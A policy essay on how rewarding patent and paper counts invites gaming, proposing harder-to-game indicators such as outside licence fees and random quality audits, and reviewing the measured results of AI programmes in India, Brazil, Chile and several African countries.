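Once officials reward a count, people change their behavior to raise it, and it no longer measures what it did. China's patent subsidies are the best-documented example, and India may face a milder version. IANS's *India must shift to value‑driven patent ecosystem* reports that India's patent filings passed 140,000 in the 2026 financial year. Filings by residents rose 46%, with strong participation from start-ups and educational institutions. Nasscom responded by calling for a shift from a "filing-led mindset" to one based on value. Indian inventiveness may also have grown, but filing counts alone cannot distinguish that from a greater tendency to file.

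The temptation can be written as a simple condition. A worthless application pays when

reward > filing cost + chance of an audit × penalty

Suppose a ministry pays $1,000 for each patent application, filing costs $300, and auditors check one application in twenty. A dishonest applicant would lose money on average only if the penalty exceeded $14,000. Few ministries would fine a university that much for a weak patent, so lowering the reward is easier than deterring abuse with fines.

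A ministry can make its indicators harder to game by not using them to award funding. It could publish paper and patent counts only to describe the country's output, and award grants by asking experts to read each team's three best pieces of work. A team would then gain nothing by splitting one result into ten papers.

If a ministry does want to reward results, it can look for actions that cost an outsider money. A licence fee from an unrelated company is better evidence of a useful invention than a patent application, because the company has no reason to pay for a useless one. If fees from related companies count, companies will license patents to their own subsidiaries. Patent renewals are also informative if the owner pays the whole fee.

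A ministry could check patent quality cheaply by drawing 200 AI patents at random each year and asking foreign examiners whether each is new, useful and really about AI. If they approved 40%, the true share would probably lie between 33% and 47%, which is precise enough to detect a collapse in quality. Nobody could game the check by improving a few showpiece patents, because every patent would have the same chance of selection.

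Surveys of AI use could supplement these measures, because anonymous respondents have nothing to gain by exaggerating. All the better indicators have drawbacks, though. Patent licences and renewals take years to appear, and they favour large companies over new firms with good ideas but no customers. In a country with only 30 AI patents, officials would do better to read all of them than to calculate any indicator.

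### What programmes have achieved

By June 2026, more than 80 countries had published national AI strategies, but they included only one of the 25 countries that the World Bank classed as low-income in 2025, Rwanda. Stanford HAI warns that a strategy shows intent rather than progress, and the same is true of announcements of research money.

India's government committed 30.6 billion rupees to research in AI, robotics, cybersecurity and related fields, according to CSET's *Behind India's AI patent boom*. India's AI papers and patent filings have risen, but they might have risen without the money, so the growth does not measure its effect. The World Bank cites the IndiaAI mission, which offers computing power at reduced prices, and BHASHINI, which has made public records more accessible to AI developers. Both supply useful inputs, but cheaper computing is valuable only if it leads to better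 products or research.

The clearer Indian result comes from the use of AI weather forecasts in the state of Telangana, which led some farmers to raise their spending by as much as a third, while others made net savings of up to $560. These are the upper ends of the ranges, so the typical farmer gained less.

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence released Latam-GPT, a model intended to suit Latin America's languages and cultures. Its value now depends on whether people choose it over global models. The benefit of VICTOR, a system that Brazil's supreme court uses to convert scanned documents into machine-readable text, is easier to measure. VICTOR cut the time needed to decide whether a case is eligible for appeal from 40 minutes to five seconds, but this is one step in a long process, so cases may not finish sooner.

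In mid-2025, researchers were also still studying whether Brazilian AI patents make companies more productive. The results would be especially useful because almost all existing estimates come from richer countries. *Can Artificial Intelligence foster economic catch-up in Latin America?*, from the United Nations University institute UNU-MERIT, reports that medium-sized companies hold 37% of Brazilian AI patents and very large ones 27%.

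The African research network Masakhane builds collections of text and speech from African speakers, which developers can use to train AI. No single company has much reason to pay for a shared resource like this, so the case for public support is strong, even though the benefits will appear in other people's products.

Studies in Africa have measured the results of several AI tools. In Ghana, pupils who used Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message, for two half-hour sessions a week gained nearly a year of learning over eight months, at about $5 per pupil. In a randomised trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more and sought care more often. Nuru, a phone app that can work offline, diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural advisers.

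These results favour adapted tools over frontier models, but successful pilots are more likely to attract attention than failed ones. The World Bank finds that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care. A government could collect better evidence at little cost. If 500 qualified teams apply for subsidised computing and the budget covers 200, officials could pick the recipients by lottery and compare the funded and unfunded teams three years later.
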